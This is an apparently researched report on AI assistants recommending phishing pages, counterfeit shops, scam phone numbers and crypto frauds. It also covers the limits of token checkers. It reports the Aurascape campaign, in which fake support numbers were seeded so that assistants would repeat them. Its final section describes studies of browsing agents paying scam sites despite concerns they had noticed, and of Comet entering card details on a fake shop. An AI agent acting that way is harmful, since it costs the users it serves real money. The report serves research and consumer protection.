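In 2026, two companies came closer than Tang and colleagues to measuring how often an ordinary question leads to fraud. They asked live assistants questions a customer might ask, such as where to log in to a bank or buy a brand of sandals, and checked the sites in the answers. Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of answers about login pages. Podqi, which protects brands against counterfeits, found risky sites in about 9% of answers about shopping.

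### Login pages

Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity everyday questions about several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, such as how to access an account online. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. About 58 of these links (0.28%) were malicious, and they appeared in about 49 answers.

The rate per answer is six times the rate per link because one malicious link is enough to make an answer count. The average answer had 7.1 links. If each link had an independent 0.28% chance of being malicious, the share of answers with at least one would be

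$$1 - (1 - 0.0028)^{7.1} \approx 0.020$$

or 2.0%. The real share is a little lower because some answers contained more than one malicious link. There can't have been many of these. With 58 links in 49 answers, at least 40 of the answers had exactly one.

A bad link's position in an answer probably affects how many people click it, but the 0.28% figure doesn't account for position. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a copy of the Wells Fargo login page at a misspelled address. Another assistant, asked about the official Kohl's website, recommended a fake shop.

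With only 49 bad answers, sampling error alone means the true rate for these questions could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 2.2%. The range would be wider if most of the bad answers concerned the same few brands.

An academic study supports a figure of this size. Zhang, Ye and colleagues, using mostly everyday search topics, classed as unsafe 0.23% to 0.34% of the sites that assistants cited. The assistants averaged 4.3 links per response, so roughly 1.0% to 1.5% of answers would include an unsafe site. Perplexity had the lowest rate of the six assistants in this study but returned the most malicious results in Netcraft's, so product rankings may depend on the questions asked.

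Netcraft gives no comparable figure for ordinary search, so its test can't show whether the assistants made users less safe. Netcraft also treats the malicious links as confirmation that scammers are using generative engine optimization, but the data don't establish this, because a phishing page can appear in an answer even if its maker never thought about assistants. The contrast with the company's 2025 test doesn't show that scammers have changed their methods either, because the 2025 test used models without web search.

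### Shops

In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset (Antipov 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, in Russian). It asked what the top websites for buying a brand were, whether the brand shipped internationally and what its regional websites were (Landymore 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

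Podqi's definition of "risky" is much broader than fraud. It covers shops that impersonate a known brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains. A counterfeit seller may deliver the goods, and an abandoned domain harms nobody until someone takes it over. Podqi includes abandoned domains because a scammer who takes one over benefits from any assistant that still recommends it.

The 9% also includes answers that warned the user about the site. The table shows what the assistants did with the risky sites. The last two columns were calculated from the published percentages.

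| What the assistant did | Share of answers with a risky site | Share of all 6,795 answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the site as a place to shop | 57% | 5.1% | 349 |
| Listed it without a warning | 34% | 3.1% | 208 |
| Warned the user against it | 9% | 0.8% | 55 |

About one in 20 answers endorsed a risky site. In one such answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic.

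ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, the highest share of the three. If each assistant gave a third of the answers, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the 55 warnings, while Perplexity and Gemini together gave about a dozen in roughly 430 answers with a risky site. Gemini did best overall because it seldom mentioned such sites, but its users could expect few warnings when it did.

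The results also fit the view that missing information causes many bad answers. When asked about regional stores or international shipping, the assistants gave risky sites 16% of the time, and they sometimes invented regional stores for brands that had none. If a brand has no Australian store, for example, the only site claiming to be one may be fake. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones.

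Antipov reports that the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. The assistants may have improved, but the rounds may also have differed. The 6,795 answers work out to exactly 45 per brand, or 15 per brand from each assistant if the assistants answered equally often. Because 15 is odd, it can't be split into two equal rounds, so Podqi probably didn't ask exactly the same set of questions twice.

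Some of Podqi's labels may also be wrong. AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests security software, says in *Fake-Shops Detection Certification 2025* (2025) that recognizing fraudulent shops remains technically difficult and few products do it well enough to pass its test.

Researchers at Norton, which makes one of the products that laboratory tested, reported a 54% rise in malicious content served to chatbots, according to Stark (2026) in *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams*. The claim comes without a starting figure or a method, so it could mean a rise from 0.1% of answers to about 0.15%, or from 10% to about 15%. Stark couldn't reproduce one of Norton's examples using the same query, although repeated tests turned up at least one shop that looked fake. When Techlicious, a consumer technology site, asked Norton for numbers to go with an earlier survey on holiday shopping,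 the company had none.

### Why the rates differ

The rates from live assistants range from well under 1% to more than 20%:

| Study | Questions | What counted as a bad answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (SEO-Bench) | Search terms that had led to spam on Google | The references included one particular spam site | 0.3% |
| Netcraft | Where to log in to large banks and retailers | Any malicious link | 1.7% |
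| Podqi | Where to buy 151 brands | Any risky site, even with a warning | 9% |
| Luo and colleagues | 40 queries in six languages | A malicious link cited in the answer itself, with no warning or safer alternative | 16% |
| Guerra and colleagues | Questions on obscure subjects, often in the planted page's own terms | Planted content with no warning nearby | 22% |

SEO-Bench reports the lowest rate, partly because it looked for only one site per query. Guerra and colleagues report the highest rate, because they planted the pages themselves.

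Netcraft's and Podqi's results differ even though both asked plausible customer questions and three of the assistants were the same. Part of the gap arises because Podqi's total includes warnings and links that the assistants didn't endorse. Counting only recommendations lowers Podqi's figure from 9% to 5%, and counting only well-known brands would lower it further.

The type of question matters too. A bank has one correct login page, while a request for the best places to buy a brand calls for a list, and a longer list is more likely to include a bad site. But length alone can't explain the gap. At a rate of 0.28% per link, an answer would need about 34 links to have a 9% chance of including a malicious one. Either Podqi's questions brought up a higher proportion of bad sites or its definition covered many sites that Netcraft's would not, and probably both.

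Nearly everyone who publishes such figures for login pages and shops sells protection against the problem. Netcraft monitors and removes scam sites for brands, and advises them in its report to do more monitoring. Podqi's customers are the companies whose names the fake shops use. A commercial interest can influence which questions a company asks and what it calls risky, and these choices greatly affect the result, though the interest doesn't make the counts wrong. The academic figures make the login result easier to believe. Podqi's 9% has no similar check, and it shouldn't be read as the chance that an ordinary shopping question leads to a scam.

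The assistants' makers have an interest in the opposite conclusion to Podqi's. Google and OpenAI responded that they continue to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its high scores in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

### Fake support numbers

An audit of links can miss phone scams. If an assistant gives a scammer's number as an airline's helpline and cites a page on a university website, someone checking the link will see a respectable domain.

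In December 2025, researchers at Aurascape, which sells security tools for AI, described a campaign of this kind. The scammers put phone numbers in YouTube descriptions, Yelp reviews, and PDFs and web pages that they uploaded to compromised government and university sites and to popular WordPress blogs. When the researchers asked an assistant for Emirates' official reservations number, it gave a scam call center's number and described it as official. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, with step-by-step booking instructions.

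The text on these pages was easy for a model to find and copy. According to Gizmodo's account of the research, the scammers matched the wording of likely questions, used simple question-and-answer or list formats, and repeatedly put the airline's name next to the number. A search for an airline's phone number would closely match such a page.

The campaign also made separate sources appear to agree, since an assistant could find the same phone number on a university site, a video platform and a review site. The criminals who redirected drug searches around 2010 also used hacked university sites, but they needed visitors to click through to a pharmacy, while a phone scammer only needs the number to appear in the assistant's answer.

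Other companies had described this tactic before Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real-world campaign of its kind. ZeroFox's July security bulletin, *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), shows a fake support number in a document on a University of Texas website and then in an AI answer on Google. ZeroFox's list of sites also includes those of two other American universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator, and the quotations section of Goodreads, a book review site. By August, the OECD's database of AI incidents had an entry, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), on users who lost money after Google's and OpenAI's systems showed them fake customer-service numbers.

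Some scammers create their own pages instead of breaking into trusted sites. In *Engine fault search engine poisoning targets airline support numbers*, the security company CYJAX describes more than 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa, all on a free hosting service run by Cloudflare. That figure counts the pages scammers made, which may have little relation to how many reached an assistant's answers.

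None of these reports measures how often assistants give out scam numbers. Gizmodo tried a few questions after Aurascape's announcement and got no fake numbers. Perplexity refused to give any number for Emirates, explained that many of those online belonged to third parties, and sent the reporter to the airline's own website. Perplexity may have fixed the specific case the researchers had publicized. In other tests, Aurascape found that assistants gave the correct number but drew on pages that also contained scam numbers.

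The only percentage available, 36%, is for wrong phone numbers rather than fraudulent sites. It comes from *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, an article by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which ran 178 questions about companies' phone numbers through seven assistants. A wrong number may be out of date, belong to another department or be invented by the model. When the agency asked six models for its own contact details, four gave a phone number and only one was right, which suggests that assistants often get numbers wrong even when no scammer is involved.

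In September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* described ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI directing people to fake call centers for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman (2026) reported in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* that travelers had lost thousands of dollars through fake call-center numbers that Google displayed. Both reports are compatible with Google's 2025 claim that its protections cut airline customer-service scams in search by more than 80%. Up to one in five of these scams could remain, and scammers may have since found ways around the protections.

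### From a bad answer to a lost payment

The cases above show that people do lose money. *AI Search Poisoning*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud, describes one case, in which a man named Rivlin called a fake support line. He gave his credit card details because the person who answered knew the correct pickup location and quoted accurate prices, which would make the scam hard for any caller to spot. He found fraudulent charges the next morning.

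Neither individual cases nor the audits can show how common such losses are, because in the audits the researchers asked the questions themselves and no customers were involved. The number of victims depends heavily on what users do next. If people asked assistants a million login questions and 1.7% of the answers contained a malicious link, there would be 17,000 bad answers. That would produce 170 victims if one in 100 recipients entered a password on the fake page, but only about two if one in 10,000 did. Both of these shares are invented, and no study here measures the real one.

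The closest evidence comes from Ask Silver, which counted hundreds of visitors a day reaching scam shops through AI recommendations. Some of those visitors will have left without paying.

### Crypto questions

None of these audits reports a rate for crypto. Netcraft asked about banks and retailers, Podqi about consumer brands, and the phone-number reports mostly concern travel. Luo and colleagues included a set of keywords about the MetaMask wallet, but they took them from a malicious page, so the results don't show what happens when someone simply asks where to download the wallet.

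Some crypto questions resemble ones the audits covered. A request for the official site of a popular wallet is much like a login question, because there is one correct answer and the real company's site competes with the fakes. A question about a little-known token is closer to Podqi's questions about small brands and regional stores, where risky sites were more common. Applying either company's percentage to crypto would be a guess.

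A proper audit would use real users' questions, in roughly the proportions they ask them, and run the same questions through an ordinary search engine. It would record whether the assistant recommended, listed or warned against each fraudulent site, and it would check phone numbers and app downloads as well as links. It would also need roughly 2,600 answers to measure a rate of about 1.7% to within half a percentage point, even if all the answers were independent.

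Deciding which answers are bad would be harder for crypto tokens than for shops. An auditor can compare a fake Wells Fargo page with the bank's real one on the day of the test. But a token that ends in a rug pull may look like any other new token until its makers drain the liquidity, so the auditor would have to save the answers and check them again weeks or months later.

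## Can a crypto claim be checked against anything the scammer does not control?

An auditor can wait weeks to see whether a token's makers drain its liquidity, but a buyer has to decide beforehand, often with little time. In *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots*, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2022) studied tokens on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain, a cheaper blockchain that runs the same kinds of contract, and found that about 60% of the tokens were active for less than a day.

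Many new tokens are also fraudulent. *Trade or Trick?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined the 21,778 tokens listed between May and December 2020 on Uniswap V2, an Ethereum exchange where anyone can list a token. It classified more than 10,000 as scams, which had earned at least $16 million from about 40,000 potential victims. The researchers labeled some scams by hand and found the rest through links to known scammers and a trained classifier, so part of the count is inferred.

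An assistant can look up a token's search ranking, reviews, trading volume, audits and safety scores. These signals help only if a scammer can't produce them, or can't do so cheaply enough to profit. The scam itself costs very little. Cernera and colleagues put the average cost of a simple rug pull on BNB Smart Chain at 0.03 BNB (the chain's own currency), or about $9 at the time, not counting the liquidity the scammer adds and later withdraws.

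### Popularity for sale

Neither a search advertisement nor a high search ranking is evidence about a token's contract. Advertisers pay for their position. A high ranking in the ordinary results is harder to buy, but spammers have long bought links and hacked respected websites to get one.

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) describes a large market for fake Amazon reviews. From March to October 2020, about 23 Facebook groups were active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for fake reviews per group, or roughly 13,000 requests a day in total. The reviewers are real people, so checking that an account belongs to a person would not expose them. In *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), 75% of the paid reviewers interviewed had found the work through targeted Facebook advertisements. Both studies concern ordinary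 products, but a fake wallet or exchange could recruit reviewers in the same way.

Social media activity measures attention, which scams also attract. *Give and Take* (2024) examines giveaway scams on Twitter, YouTube and Twitch, in which a website promises to return double the coins a visitor sends. These offers are more dangerous when they reach a large audience.

Scammers can fake trading volume even though each trade is a real transaction on the blockchain, because the same person can be both buyer and seller, a practice known as wash trading. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) looked for it among meme coins, which are tokens inspired by internet jokes, characters or current events. From 34,988 coins, they selected 707 that had more than doubled in price between October 2024 and January 2025.

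They first flagged days on which a token's volume rose by more than 500% while its price moved by less than 5%, then examined who had traded. The strongest signs of wash trading were an address that bought and sold almost equal amounts on the same day, and a day on which at least 99% of the volume came from addresses that both bought and sold. They found wash trading in 282 of the 707 tokens (40%). In about half the cases, a single address did all of it.

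The median volume on a day with wash trading was $830. At Uniswap V2's fee of 0.3%, that much trading costs about $2.50 plus transaction fees. The $2.50 goes to whoever supplied the pool's liquidity, which for a new token is usually the issuer.

Mongardini and Mei also report that 82.6% of the 707 tokens showed signs of artificial growth, a broader figure that includes tokens whose price someone raised with small purchases. When summarizing this figure, they also mention concentrated ownership, which is a risk to buyers but not proof of manipulation. All 707 tokens had done unusually well, so neither percentage applies to meme coins in general.

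Market capitalization, the price of a token multiplied by the number in circulation, is even easier to inflate. In a pool like Uniswap V2's, the amounts of the two assets multiplied together stay constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds $100 and 1,000 tokens, and a billion tokens are in circulation (all invented figures). The price is $0.10, so the market capitalization is $100 million. The issuer then buys tokens with another $100:

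$$\text{tokens left} = \frac{100 \times 1{,}000}{200} = 500 \qquad \text{new price} = \frac{\$200}{500} = \$0.40$$

The market capitalization is now $400 million, although the pool holds only $200. Mongardini and Mei found that more than half of 47 meme coins with reported values above $1 billion had less than $1,000 of liquidity.

A token's listing can depend on the same manipulated figures. DexScreener, a website that tracks new tokens, automatically lists a token once it has a pool and some initial trading. CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko have stricter conditions, such as a working website and trading on an exchange they follow. Wash trading can help a token reach their minimum volume and rank higher on DexScreener, which sorts by volume. High volume, a high ranking and a listing may all result from one person's trades, so an assistant may be wrong to count them as three separate favorable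 signals.

The number of holders is no more reliable, because one person can control many addresses. Xia and colleagues identified 41,118 addresses used to help scammers on Uniswap. Some issuers spread their holdings over new addresses so that ownership looks less concentrated. Early buyers may also be software. Cernera and colleagues found 130 addresses that had traded in 235,777 pools, typically within seconds of a pool's opening. Their operators probably had not evaluated each token first.

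### Five good signs from one wallet

Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, followed 83 Telegram channels that told subscribers when to buy a particular token, supposedly so they could profit as its price rose. In 2,629 of 3,677 cases (71.5%), the token was a honeypot, meaning that ordinary buyers could put money in but not get it out.

One of these tokens was VAULT, which a channel promoted on October 11, 2022. Someone who looked it up within minutes of the announcement could have found five encouraging signs on the blockchain:

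| What a buyer could see | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Money in the pool | The token's creator deposited 10 BNB and 120,000 VAULT |
| Trading before the announcement | The creator made 30 small trades |
| Successful sales | The creator alternated between buying and selling |
| Several large buyers | The creator had given 35 BNB to four new addresses that morning, and these addresses made the purchases |
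| A sharp rise in price | The same four addresses each bought in amounts of 1 to 3 BNB |

All five signs came from one account, which had received 50 BNB at 9:32 that morning. The contract delivered tokens only to approved addresses. The creator approved the four addresses at 9:52, and the channel announced VAULT at 14:00. Another 33 addresses then spent 5.74 BNB, about $1,589, and received no tokens.

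The four approved addresses sold their holdings at about 14:21. The channel then posted a chart advertising a gain of 2,000% and deleted the token's address from its announcement, which made the claim harder to check. At 17:59 the creator emptied the pool and used the money to launch another honeypot.

This pattern was typical of the 2,629 cases, in which addresses working with the token's creator made up 10.6% of the traders but 72.5% of the purchases by value and 92.6% of the sales. The creators profited 99.3% of the time and made about $7.1 million in total.

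An assistant could have exposed VAULT's large buyers by checking where their money came from. A shared source of funds is strong evidence that traders are connected, and the issuer can't erase the transfers. But finding none is only weak evidence that the traders are independent, because issuers can send funds through an exchange that pools many customers' money. Cernera and colleagues stopped tracing when they reached such a service.

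Blockchain records also could not prove who ran a Telegram channel. Channels repeatedly promoted tokens from the same small groups of addresses, which suggests close cooperation, but the researchers say they can't definitively link the channels' administrators to those addresses.

### What "audited" means

In a contract audit, a security firm reviews a particular version of a project's code for mistakes and dangerous features. Promoters often say only that the project was "audited", without saying what the firm examined or when.

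*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* covers 135 security incidents from the first half of 2026, with total losses of about $940 million. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) found an earlier public audit for 68 of the affected projects and compared each audit's scope with the route the attacker took. The route was outside the scope of every audit they found in 46 cases and within the scope of at least one in 20. The other two cases were unclear.

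One attack came through another company's script on the website of Polymarket, a prediction market. In another, attackers took over accounts with special authority at Drift Protocol, an exchange, causing a $285 million loss. An audit of the contract code would have been little help in assessing either risk.

Among audited projects, incidents outside the audits' scope accounted for 94.4% of losses, or 72.1% excluding the two largest incidents. Audits that did cover the relevant code were often old, with a median of 18 months between audit and attack.

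The dataset includes only projects that were attacked, so these figures can't show how many losses audits prevented, and they don't show that audits are useless. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells security reviews that go beyond the usual scope, and the results support the case for its product.

Most of the incidents are attacks on projects, whereas a rug pull is a fraud by the project's own issuer. But a dishonest issuer could use the same gap, for example by having one contract audited and selling a token that runs on another. An assistant should find the report on the auditor's own website and compare the contract address and code version with those of the token on sale. This can be difficult because, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), dozens of firms publish audits in different formats and classify their findings differently. Gattermayer and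 colleagues mention a standard for recording audits on the blockchain itself, but it is still a draft.

### How a token checker works

A token checker is a website or service that scores a token or contract for signs of fraud. It can read the contract's code, simulate a purchase and sale, or examine who holds the token and its liquidity. Many combine these methods.

Reading a token's code can reveal what powers the owner has over other people's tokens. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (Huynh, Dau and colleagues, 2023) reports an inspection of 1,859 Uniswap tokens that people could buy but not profitably sell, which the paper calls trapdoors and many checkers call honeypots. In some, the owner could decide which addresses were allowed to trade or suspend trading altogether. In others, the owner could limit sale sizes or raise the fee until a seller received nothing. About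 23% of all the Uniswap tokens collected for the study had no published source code, so a checker would have to work from the compiled program or the token's behavior.

A simulation tests what the contract does. Cernera and colleagues' tool, HoneyCheck, makes a private copy of the blockchain's current state and gives a new address some imaginary money. It calculates how many tokens the money should buy, makes the purchase on the copy, and compares the result:

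$$\text{buying fee} = \frac{\text{tokens expected} - \text{tokens received}}{\text{tokens expected}}$$

If the pool should deliver 1,000 tokens and 950 arrive, the fee is 5%. For an ordinary buyer of VAULT, the fee was 100%. HoneyCheck then gives the exchange permission to move the tokens, waits for a chosen length of time and tries to sell them all. It labels the token a honeypot if the permission or sale fails, or if the buying or selling fee exceeds 90%.

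Other tools set different fee limits. TrapdoorAnalyser, by Huynh and colleagues, counts a fee above 30% as a failed test, and the researchers report that popular online checkers set limits between 10% and 50%. A token that takes half of every sale would therefore pass HoneyCheck but fail TrapdoorAnalyser. An assistant would help the user more by reporting the measured fee than by repeating a label such as "low risk".

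In the simplest rug pull, the issuer takes back the liquidity. This requires no trap in the token's contract, so neither reading the code nor simulating a sale would detect it. Cernera and colleagues' 2022 study looked for pools with one deposit and one withdrawal, in which a single address removed at least 99% of the liquidity. On BNB Smart Chain, 266,340 pools fitted this description, or 64% of the pools for tokens that lasted less than a day.

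Checkers therefore also look at who can withdraw the pool. Some issuers put their claim on the pool in a separate contract that is supposed to lock the claim until a set date. The lock protects buyers only if that contract prevents earlier withdrawal.

### Why a pass can mislead

A simulation shows whether a sale would succeed at that moment, but the same sale may fail a minute later if the owner can change the rules. Huynh and colleagues describe a token whose selling fee began at 0%. The creator later raised it to 1,000%, which made every sale fail with what looked like an innocent arithmetic error. Some other trapdoor tokens allowed free trading at first to attract more buyers.

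An owner can also wait for a purchase and then ban that buyer from selling. A simulation run before the purchase can't detect a ban that doesn't exist yet. Cernera and colleagues think this method is harder to use on a large scale, because the owner has to keep adding addresses to the ban list.

Some contracts treat a very quick sale differently from a later one, so a checker that buys and sells at once can miss a scam. When HoneyCheck sold immediately, it found 1,095 tokens that nobody could resell. Waiting ten seconds revealed 191 more, and waiting up to ten minutes revealed no others. However, scammers who know how long a checker waits could choose a longer delay.

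Scammers also hide the owner's powers from checkers that read code. They may give a list of banned addresses a harmless name or put the restriction in a second contract whose code they don't publish. Some issuers publicly give up ownership of a contract after secretly giving another of their addresses the same control. A checker that looks only at the official owner would report that nobody can change the rules.

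But dangerous powers don't always indicate fraud. Huynh and colleagues found that the creator of Lido DAO Token, then the 57th-ranked cryptocurrency on CoinMarketCap, could suspend transfers, but they had no evidence that the creator meant harm. Such a power is still a real risk, but a checker that condemned every token with it would raise many false alarms.

Scammers can even use a contract's code as bait. *The Art of The Scam* (Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) studied contracts that seem to contain a mistake through which a reader who spots it could take their money. The reader must first send some money in, and a second, hidden feature keeps it. The paper's tool scanned more than two million contracts and identified 690 of these traps, which had 240 victims and earned their makers over $90,000. Manual checks confirmed that 87% of the contracts the tool reported were real traps.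 The traps caught people who could read code but missed one detail, and an AI agent that looks for profitable contracts could make the same mistake.

### How many scams do checkers miss?

Researchers have tested two well-known checkers, GoPlus and Honeypot.is, on thousands of known traps. The share they caught varies enormously:

| Test | GoPlus | Honeypot.is |
|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues: 11,943 trapdoor tokens on Uniswap | 60.1% | not tested |
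| Cernera and colleagues: 1,859 hand-labeled tokens | 59.6% | 87.1% |
| Cernera and colleagues: 1,492 honeypots from Telegram | 9.2% | 57.4% |

The last row is a poor guide to what a buyer would have seen. Cernera and colleagues ran the commercial checkers long after the scams, when many pools were empty and some owners may have removed the restrictions. Honeypot.is missed 636 tokens. It rated 388 of them "unknown", often because too little liquidity remained for a test, and 221 "low risk". HoneyCheck instead recreated the blockchain as it was when each channel made its announcement. It also supplied the labels for this test, so no other checker could have scored higher.

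The two results near 60% for GoPlus don't independently confirm each other, because the tests overlap. The 1,859 tokens in the second row come from Huynh and colleagues' own collection and are also among their 11,943. Huynh and colleagues also gave GoPlus credit for reporting any relevant risk, while Cernera and colleagues required it to label the token a honeypot.

Huynh and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they were presenting a competing tool. That tool had created the labels for the 11,943 tokens, so its perfect score on them means little. The team therefore labeled another 290 tokens by hand. GoPlus found 132 of the 137 tokens whose owner could manipulate fees, but only 107 of the 182 whose owner could suspend trading.

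On the 1,859 hand-labeled tokens, HoneyCheck caught 90.2%, only slightly more than Honeypot.is. Some of the tokens it missed contained restrictions that the owner had never switched on. It raised no false alarms on 967 tokens from a list reviewed by PancakeSwap, the main exchange on BNB Smart Chain, but small, honest tokens with unusual trading rules would be a harder test than these established ones.

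These tests concern tokens that buyers can't sell, which is only one kind of fraud. *SoK* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) listed 34 causes of rug pulls and compared them with the documented features of 14 checkers. Together the checkers covered 25 causes, and De.Fi, which had the broadest coverage, covered 21. None covered fake liquidity locks, wash trading or transfers of ownership.

Sun and colleagues then tried the checkers on 30 real cases, half with a single cause and half with several. No checker identified more than eight of the 15 single-cause cases. Dexanalyzer was designed to detect the cause in only four of the 15 and found all four, which gave it a hit rate of 100%. Only De.Fi identified a case in which the issuer had drained the pool. GoPlus did best on the cases with several causes, finding half of the causes on average. The sample is small and the products may have improved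 since 2024, but a high hit rate means little unless the reader knows which frauds the checker looks for.

An invented example shows why coverage matters. Suppose 40 of 100 new tokens are frauds: 20 are honeypots, and the other 20 have creators who will drain the pool. The checkers in the table never reject an honest token.

| Checker | Tokens that pass | Frauds among them | Chance that a token with a pass is a fraud |
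|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of honeypots | 88 | 28 | 32% |
| Catches 90% of honeypots | 82 | 22 | 27% |
| Catches 90% of both kinds | 64 | 4 | 6% |

Making the checker much better at finding honeypots barely helps the buyer, because the other 20 frauds still pass. The last checker would be hard to build because, although it could detect that an issuer can withdraw the liquidity, some honest issuers can too, and rejecting their tokens would produce false alarms.

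Accuracy figures for research tools can also leave out the hardest cases. *RPHunter* (2025), which presents a detector that combines code with transaction records, collected 1,048 rug pulls but excluded 131 without source code and 272 without a transaction history. A new token has almost no transaction history on launch day and may have no published code.

### Fake exchanges and fake checkers

The owner of an exchange or wallet site may control everything a visitor sees there, including the account balance. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Cryptocurrency Exchange Scams*, found more than 1,500 fraudulent domains and over 300 fake apps that targeted users of crypto exchanges. Some of the apps had reached major stores, including Google Play, so a listing in an official store did not prove that an app was genuine. They traced losses of at least $520,000 to these scams. They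 grouped the domains into 94 families and the apps into 30, which suggests that a few operators were behind many of them.

A checking site can also be fake. It could display "safe" for whatever token its owner is selling, and an assistant that found the page through search might cite it as an independent test. The site could also be a wallet drainer, which gets visitors to approve the transfer of their assets, perhaps by presenting the approval as a wallet scan. Visitors can lose several assets with one signature. *SolPhishHunter* (2025) links the spread of drainers on the Solana blockchain to a type of phishing in which a single transaction contains multiple transfers.

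None of these studies counts fake checking sites, so it is unclear how often people meet one. Users can protect themselves by avoiding any checking site that asks for a seed phrase, a payment or a signature before it gives a score. The site has no good reason to ask, because checking a token requires only its public address, and a simulation can use an imaginary account. An assistant can avoid the search results by sending the token's address directly to a checker that its developers chose in advance, or by running its own simulation.

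### What the blockchain can and cannot show

A token's issuer writes its contract but can't secretly rewrite the record of past transactions or change how the blockchain runs the code. Those are the firmest grounds for a check. They answer narrower questions than the ones buyers usually ask:

| Readable on the blockchain | Not established by that record |
|---|---|
| Which address created the token | Who controls that address |
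| How many addresses hold the token | How many people own it |
| Whether a simulated sale succeeds now | Whether a real sale will succeed tomorrow |
| Whether trades took place | Whether the traders were independent |
| Who withdrew the liquidity | Whether they had planned to from the start |

Even the left-hand column depends on how an assistant reads the record. Some of the traps that Ferreira Torres and colleagues found exploited information that Etherscan, a popular website for viewing Ethereum transactions, did not display clearly. A summary on such a site is more convenient than the underlying data, but it can leave out the transaction that matters.

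Intent is especially hard to infer. In 21,122 of the suspected rug pulls on BNB Smart Chain, nobody had bought the token before its creator withdrew the liquidity. A scammer who found no victims and an honest developer whose project attracted no interest would leave the same record. Cernera and colleagues' count is therefore better evidence of how often pools opened and closed this way than of how many people set out to steal.

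A token's name is even weaker evidence. The same study found 22,002 suspected scam tokens on BNB Smart Chain that shared a name with an existing cryptocurrency, and another 4,638 that used the name of a well-known company or website. Each token had a different address, so an assistant can tell a copy from the original if it knows the right address. It has to get that address from outside the blockchain, for example from the company. A fake company website will supply the wrong one.

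## What changes when the agent can act

A person who gets a fake company's address from an assistant still has to open a wallet and approve the payment, and may notice something odd along the way. A browsing agent can find the address, open the wallet and approve the payment after a single request. In the invented wallet example, where one in ten users acted on the bad recommendation, an agent that always acted on it would raise the number of victims from 90 to 900 in 100,000.

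Real agents act on only some of what they see. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they act by rebuilding 363 reported scam websites as local copies, where no real money could move.

### Agents on scam websites

The researchers gave six agents, each running on a different model, ordinary requests such as booking a rental or downloading a program. Each agent started on the scam site, so the test covers only the last step of the fraud. Every site showed some sign of fraud before the final action. One rental site, for example, asked for a $150 deposit to a private owner and stated that the deposit would not count toward the rent. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final action, regardless of what it then told the user.

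| Model | Deceived, all scams | Investment fraud | Wallet drainers and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 32% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 30% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 32% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 41% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 58% | 17% |

Agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a wallet. When the user's request included a recovery phrase, no agent typed it into a scam site. These agents would therefore probably not give a recovery phrase to a fake wallet app, but they would often send a deposit to a fake investment platform. Other agents may be less careful with secrets. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* reports that plain websites, with no hidden instructions, got private data from agents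 even when the user had told them not to share it.

Browser protection is also weaker against payment scams. *ReDence* (2026) tested four protection tools on scam sites that its own detector had found. At least one tool flagged 61.2% of the sites that stole login details, but only 17.4% of the others.

When asked whether a site was legitimate, the agents in ScamWorld identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site charged 200 rubles to release a bonus of 100 rubles, but still paid. Agents that explained why they continued despite a concern usually cited the user's request, as if it covered any terms the website added.

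Wu and colleagues allowed two of the models to check other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs.

Some real scams might deceive the models more often than these rates suggest, because many fake shops show no sign of fraud before they take the money. Stronger models might do better, though, since most of those tested are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families. The study also didn't compare the models with people, so it can't show whether people would have lost less.

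Earlier tests of a commercial product gave similarly mixed results. In *Scamlexity* (2025), researchers at the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to buy an Apple Watch there. Sometimes Comet refused or asked the user to complete the checkout, but in other runs it filled in the user's saved address and card details and placed the order. In another test, it opened a link in a fake bank email, reached a real phishing page and helped the user fill in the login form. Guardio gives no counts, so the tests show that these failures happen but not how often. In the company's 2026 follow-up, *AgenticBlabbering*, Comet flagged three versions of a phishing page and accepted the fourth, all in under four minutes.

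### Installing a skill

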